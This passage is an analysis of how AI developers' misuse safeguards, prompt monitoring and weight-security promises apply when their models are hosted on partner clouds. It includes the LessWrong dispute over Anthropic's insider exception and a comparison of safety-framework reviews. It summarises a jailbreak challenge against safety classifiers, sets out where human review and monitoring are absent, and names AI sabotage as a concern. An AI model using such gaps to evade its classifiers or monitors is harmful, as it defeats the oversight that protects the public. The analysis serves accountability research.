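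Amazon makes three different statements about who can see the data, and they are easy to confuse:

- For GPT-6 Astra, customers do not have to opt into sharing their data with OpenAI.
- For the GPT-5.6 models released in July, the hardware prevents "operator access at the chip", meaning that the people who run the machines can't read data while the chip processes it.
- For the two cybersecurity offerings released in August, Daybreak Red and Daybreak Blue, the design prevents anyone from accessing customers' prompts or outputs.

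All three statements allow for automated safeguards. The model has to process the prompt, and a classifier on the same machine can process it too, block the answer and delete everything without anyone reading it. The statement about Astra is the weakest of the three because it covers only OpenAI, so AWS might still store and review prompts, and because it leaves customers free to share data.

If the statement about the cyber offerings is right and no one can access prompts or outputs, then no one at AWS or OpenAI can review a flagged conversation. The remaining safeguards are the model's refusals, any automated checks, and customer vetting. OpenAI or the customer's AWS account team handles enrolment. Vetting works well against strangers but poorly against a dishonest employee of an approved company or someone who has stolen its login details. Human review is useful in those cases, but Amazon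 has ruled it out for a model specially trained for security work.

There is a reasonable argument for this design. When a security team uses the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems, its prompts amount to a list of those weaknesses, and a store of such prompts would be a valuable target for attackers. Defenders might refuse to use the model if anyone else could read their prompts.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which could fill part of the gap. Willing describes it as a way to monitor for safety without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. If it ran on Bedrock, OpenAI could continue its checks there without breaking Amazon's promises. Amazon does not mention it in its announcements about these models, so its use on Bedrock is unconfirmed.

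OpenAI claimed at launch to monitor all of Astra's tool-using requests, but this doesn't make clear whether requests through Bedrock are included. If they are, a monitor must be running inside AWS that doesn't need to send prompts to OpenAI. Otherwise, Bedrock may be one of the exceptions OpenAI allowed for in November, when it claimed to monitor only "most" settings. Everything Amazon has published is consistent with both possibilities.

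The distinction between first-party products and partner clouds is also becoming less clear. Amazon lets customers configure ChatGPT Work and Codex, which are OpenAI's own products, to use Astra on Bedrock. Two companies could therefore use the same app while one's requests go to OpenAI and the other's go to AWS. A safeguard that OpenAI describes as part of Codex would cover both companies if it runs in the app, but only the first if it runs on OpenAI's servers.

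### The arrangements side by side

The table shows how safeguards are applied as of autumn 2026, as far as the documents reveal. It lists a company as able to suspend a customer if the company controls the customer's account, even if it hasn't described how it would do so.

| Model and platform | Who runs the classifiers | Who sees flagged traffic | Who can suspend a customer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
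| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS operates the service; Anthropic says its classifiers apply | AWS's reviewers | AWS; Anthropic's role is unknown | Anthropic; AWS |
| Claude Opus 4 on Bedrock, May 2025 | AWS operated the service; Anthropic said its classifiers applied | Not Anthropic; AWS's role is unknown | AWS | Anthropic; InfoQ |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
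| Claude Fable on Vertex AI (Google-managed) | Google operates the service, with Anthropic's filters and its own image filter | Google stores it; Anthropic had access under the August terms | Google; Anthropic's role is unknown | Google Cloud; Anthropic |
| Claude Fable in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic; Microsoft's access is unknown | Anthropic; Microsoft's role is unknown | Anthropic |
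| GPT on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's systems detect it; OpenAI's access is unknown | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock | Unknown | Not OpenAI, unless the customer shares data; AWS's access is unknown | AWS | Amazon |
| Daybreak Red and Blue on Bedrock | Unknown | No one, by design | AWS; OpenAI's role is unknown | Amazon |
| OpenAI's models on Google Cloud (private preview) | Unknown | Unknown | Google | Google |

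It is usually clear which company operates a service but not what the other company can see or do, which accounts for most of the unknown cells. The rows for Claude are fuller mainly because Anthropic has published more about partner clouds than OpenAI has, which doesn't show that Claude is better protected there.

### Why the two kinds of document pull apart

A developer stresses how much it monitors when it writes a safety report, because it wants to persuade readers that misuse is difficult. A cloud company wants customers to believe their data is private, so its product pages emphasize how little anyone can see. Both accounts can be accurate about the same service, mainly because automated checks can monitor use without leaving anything for people to read. But each company has a reason to leave out details that would worry its audience.

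Some general statements by developers don't fit the partner clouds well. In November, Anthropic still said, in a list of policies that it applies on every platform, that its own information security programme protects retained data. That can't be true of Bedrock if the data sits in AWS and Anthropic has no access to it. AWS may protect the data just as well, but under its own programme. Anthropic most likely wrote the sentence with its own services in mind and then applied the whole list to every cloud. The same thing could have happened with its statement that its enforcement systems apply to all traffic, which is much more important for safety.

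The arrangements also change within months, so a safety report that was accurate when a model launched can be out of date while the model is still available.

### Comparing the same model across clouds

No known published test compares the same model's safeguards on different clouds. Anthropic said in 2025 that it conducts "ongoing testing for consistency" in how its safeguards perform across product surfaces, but gave no results. It is probably the only outside company that could easily run such a test for Claude, because it knows which version of the classifier each cloud should have.

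Anthropic's published results come from other kinds of test. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them answered all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. The challenge tested an earlier system, and Anthropic cautioned that its production classifiers may be less robust because they are smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

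Anthropic also tested the version it was about to release. It disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak methods to produce about 10,000 examples, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. This version is closer to what customers use, but a test run before release can't detect whether a cloud platform is later running an outdated version or a failing classifier.

Platform documents also provide little evidence of how well safeguards work. Google's page shows that it has an image filter, and Microsoft's note shows that it has guardrails, but neither gives the share of dangerous requests that get through.

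To compare the clouds fairly, a tester would send the same prompts to the same model version on each one, at about the same time and with the same settings. The tester would have to record which filter blocked each request, because a high block rate on Azure might come from Microsoft's guardrails while a high rate on OpenAI's API comes from OpenAI's classifiers. The tester would also have to choose a filter configuration on Azure, where the strictest and loosest settings might give quite different results.

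Small differences take many prompts to detect. A tester would need about 1,100 independent prompts on each cloud to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 98% block rate from a 96% one at the usual 5% significance level. The prompts would have to be more varied than those in Anthropic's release test, because variations on 25 questions don't count as independent. The difference would be worth finding, since a 96% block rate lets through twice as many attacks as a 98% one.

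Even this would test only the real-time filters. To test monitoring, someone would have to spread a simulated attack over days or weeks and record whether anyone noticed, how long detection took, and whether the account lost access. An outsider who did this without permission would break the platforms' rules. On Bedrock, the developer couldn't observe the test, so AWS would have to take part.

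## Outside reviews and the dispute over weights held by cloud partners

Outsiders can send prompts to a cloud service to see which ones it blocks, but they can't test how well a cloud company protects a model's weights, so the main public dispute about weight security was about the wording of Anthropic's policy. In November 2025, on the day Microsoft announced that it would host Claude, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its security commitments. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied in the comments. Systematic reviews of frontier safety frameworks cover many more companies but contain little about partner clouds.

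### The argument that Anthropic was breaking its policy

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force at the time, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" for models under the ASL-3 Security Standard. The promise covered attackers such as organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, Anthropic's own employees and "corporate espionage teams". It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources and can develop new kinds of attack.

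Habryka argued as follows:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include any such team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. None of the policy's exceptions covers those companies or their staff.
3. Copies of Claude's weights sit in many of the three companies' ordinary data centres. He inferred this from the number of cloud regions that offer Claude.
4. With a senior executive's backing, a cloud company's own team could get physical access to the machines that run Claude.
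5. A competent team with that access could obtain the weights.

If all of this is true, Anthropic was not protected against a group that it had promised to be protected against.

Habryka did not think a theft was likely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He had long considered Anthropic's security commitments unrealistically strict, and he didn't call its use of partner clouds reckless. He objected that the policy would mean little if Anthropic could depart from it without saying so.

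### Who counted as an insider

Anthropic's reply depended on a change it had made six months earlier. The ASL-3 Security Standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025, version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". It still promised robust controls against basic insiders, who have no such access.

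Anthropic explained the change by pointing to the harms that ASL-3 was meant to prevent. Its main worry about weapons was that many people would get a model without effective safeguards. It thought a jailbreak that works on almost any request was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to the risk. For automated AI research, it worried mainly about AI systems committing sabotage inside the company, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

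After this change, whether the promise covered a rogue engineer at a cloud company depended on the meaning of "insider". The earlier wording covered such an engineer, insider or not, unless they were also highly sophisticated and working for a state. Version 2.2 covered them only if they were not a sophisticated insider.

Karnofsky replied that the May 2025 change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He read "insider" as covering people at partner companies who have authorised access, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that he thought supported this reading. At ASL-3, he was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups, and he did not think theft by a cloud company would add much to that danger.

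The text gives each side some support. Anthropic attached its definition of insiders to the words "internal employees", and its explanation of the change refers to a "relatively small number of employees". Both suggest Anthropic meant its own staff. But the definition depends on access to certain systems, not on who employs the person. In its ASL-3 report from the same month, Anthropic also expected partners to protect against insiders, which implies that partners have them.

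Habryka's reading is somewhat better, mainly because his scenario involves a company ordering a theft. An insider threat usually means someone who betrays the organisation that trusted them, such as an engineer who steals Claude's weights against Amazon's wishes. A team that steals them on an Amazon executive's orders looks much more like corporate espionage, which Anthropic had listed as in scope.

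Karnofsky then narrowed his reading, saying he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the policy referred to "systems that process" them. The difference matters because many more people can access those systems than the weights. Habryka estimated that the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky expected Anthropic staff to outnumber outsiders in his narrower group.

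The narrower reading makes the exception more reasonable but less useful to Anthropic. A data-centre manager who can reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights no longer counts as a sophisticated insider, so the promise covers theft by that manager. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, though he wasn't personally confident of this. Anthropic's defence then rested on the security of the machines as well as the policy's wording.

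Under version 2.2, Anthropic would resolve unclear wording by following the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive. If either had already adopted Karnofsky's reading, Anthropic could claim to be following its policy even if most outsiders read it differently. Karnofsky presented the reading as his own, not as an official ruling. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, but doubted that so much specific detail was a good idea. That version, in February 2026, dropped the detailed criteria.

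### The exchange over security at the partner clouds

Clinton also wrote that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions for any of the partners Habryka named. He couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant none of the three companies could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 exclusion addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record. Anthropic's two answers are compatible, since the same standard could apply on every cloud without covering this threat on any of them. But the first answer does not rule out a partner taking the weights.

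Clinton's comment is still unusually direct evidence that Anthropic meant its security standard to cover a partner's copy of the weights. It also gives some support to the view that the current promise to maintain those protections covers partner clouds. But a forum comment is not a policy, and Anthropic didn't write Clinton's assurance into the next version.

Another commenter disputed Habryka's technical assumptions. AWS designed its Nitro System so that none of its staff can access customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. Habryka doubted that existing data centres could withstand someone with unlimited physical access. He cited a paper in which Anthropic set out the protections needed to do so, and inferred that data centres did not yet meet that standard.

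He was more worried about Microsoft, whose data centres he understood to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, but he stressed that he was "really not confident" about this. The concern now applies mainly to the Claude models that Anthropic runs on Azure hardware, and Fable and Mythos are not among those models.

The table separates the parts of Habryka's argument that readers can check against the policy from those that depend on private facts.

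| Premise | What it rests on | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams | Policy text | Well, although Anthropic promised protection against "most attackers", not every attacker |
| The three cloud companies are not among the roughly ten excluded actors | Policy text | Less well than Habryka thought |
| Cloud staff acting on company orders are not insiders | Policy text | Fairly well, but the wording is ambiguous |
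| The weights are in many ordinary data centres | Partly public facts | "Many" is likely; outsiders can't check what extra protection the sites have |
| An executive could arrange access to the machines | Private facts | Plausible, but outsiders can't check it |
| That access would be enough to obtain the weights | Private facts | Disputed |

The exception for about ten highly capable actors depends on what an actor is capable of, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the money and expertise to qualify. Habryka dismissed the exception partly because a cloud company wouldn't need a new kind of attack to steal weights from its own building, but what a particular theft would require doesn't affect who qualifies. His better objection was that counting Amazon and Google would make it hard to keep the list to about ten. Anthropic's staff relied on the insider exception instead.

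Outsiders can't conclude that Anthropic broke its policy. The policy's wording gives good but not decisive grounds for saying it did, and the rest depends on security arrangements that Anthropic and its partners keep private. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could have checked whether Anthropic had written the required account of partner environments without judging whether the partners' security was good enough.

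### OpenAI's security paper for country partnerships

In 2025, OpenAI took a different approach to security in a short paper for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with other nations. It promised that no person or organisation could reach its models, intellectual property or information systems without its direct approval, but it did not list the attackers it would resist. It also promised to keep investing in protection against insider threats, and made no exception for sophisticated insiders.

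OpenAI acknowledged that some advanced models may present Preparedness Framework risks that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments", and said it would evaluate the risk before each deployment of new models. Version 2 of the framework only implies this.

The same reasoning applies to a partner cloud. If a model were safe enough only with close monitoring, and a cloud company had promised customers that nobody would read their prompts, OpenAI might have to keep the model off that cloud. But OpenAI wrote the paper for partnerships with countries and did not explain what makes an environment incompatible. OpenAI also promised to evaluate "new models", which, read literally, could exclude an older model that moves to a new cloud.

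OpenAI could easily meet the rule on access on Bedrock by approving AWS as an organisation when it delivers the weights, without approving each AWS employee who works on the machines. It would be hard to accuse OpenAI of breaking this rule in the way that Habryka accused Anthropic, because OpenAI did not specify how much protection is enough. Anthropic had named the attackers it would resist, which made it easier to challenge.

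### What the systematic reviews measure

In its December 2025 comparison, METR quotes from the twelve published frameworks and records which of its nine elements each framework includes, but does not grade the wording. None of the nine elements concerns who hosts a model. METR quotes Anthropic's third-party environments criterion under both weight security and deployment safeguards, but only as the last item in longer passages.

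A company can therefore do very well in this comparison without covering the models on its own cloud. METR found all nine elements in Microsoft's framework and eight in Amazon's, which lacked only conditions for halting development. Neither framework covers the OpenAI and Anthropic models that the two companies host, apart from Microsoft's narrow exception for heavy fine-tuning. Cohere also counts as having deployment safeguards, although on other companies' platforms it leaves monitoring to the customer.

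METR also says that deployment safeguards work only while the weights are "securely within the possession of the developer". It probably means that safeguards fail once someone steals or publishes the weights, and Magic, a developer of coding models, makes a similar assumption in its policy. Taken literally, METR's statement would mean that no safeguard can work on Bedrock, where AWS holds a copy. Neither METR nor Magic discusses a partner that holds the weights with the developer's permission.

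Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of the same twelve companies. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for a framework that does not mention the subject to 100% for one that covers it in exemplary detail. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

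Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20%, Amazon and Microsoft at 18% each, and Cohere at 8%. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 54%, so even the leaders could have improved by adopting their competitors' practices.

None of the four groups is specifically about hosting. A partner's service could matter for risk treatment, which covers weight security and safeguards against misuse, but the overall scores don't show whether it affected the ratings. Stelling and colleagues also assessed whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the measure is well designed or the company carries it out. Anthropic's first place therefore doesn't help settle the dispute with Habryka.

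The Anthropic score is also out of date for partner clouds because it is based on version 2.2, which still included the third-party environments criterion. Stelling and colleagues chose version 2.2 because they considered it more comprehensive than Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025.

The most recent of the three reviews is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence available up to 3 June. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic received a C+ overall and a B- for safety frameworks, OpenAI received a C and a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C for both.

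The index covers companies' practices as well as their policies, but none of its 37 indicator titles mentions partner clouds. The Future of Life Institute's survey of the companies had three questions on internal deployment but no section on deployment through partners. The institute's key recommendations to Anthropic include reversing the company's retreat from its promise to pause development, but not restoring the criterion on partner environments. The nine companies graded do not include Amazon or Microsoft, two of the largest hosts.

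| Review | What it covers | Method | Does it test coverage of partner clouds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Twelve frameworks | Records which of nine elements each includes | No |
| Stelling and colleagues | Twelve frameworks | Scores 65 weighted criteria from 0% to 100% | No separate group of criteria; any effect is invisible in the overall scores |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' policies and practices | Seven experts give grades based on 37 indicators | No indicator title refers to it |

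Two developers can therefore get the same high score even if their promises differ greatly. Suppose both promise strong classifiers and constant monitoring, but one promises them wherever its model runs and the other only on its own API. If most of the second developer's customers use Bedrock, its promise protects against far less misuse.

Reviewers could test for this by asking whether a framework specifies who must run the safeguards and protect the weights when another company hosts the model. On the scale that Stelling and colleagues use, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy might score 50%, because it required an account of every partner environment but did not say who was responsible for the safeguards and the weights. Version 3.4 might score 10%. If the new criterion were one of 66 and had average weight, that drop would lower Anthropic's total by only about 0.6 percentage points, so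 readers would need to see the score for that criterion alone to notice the change.
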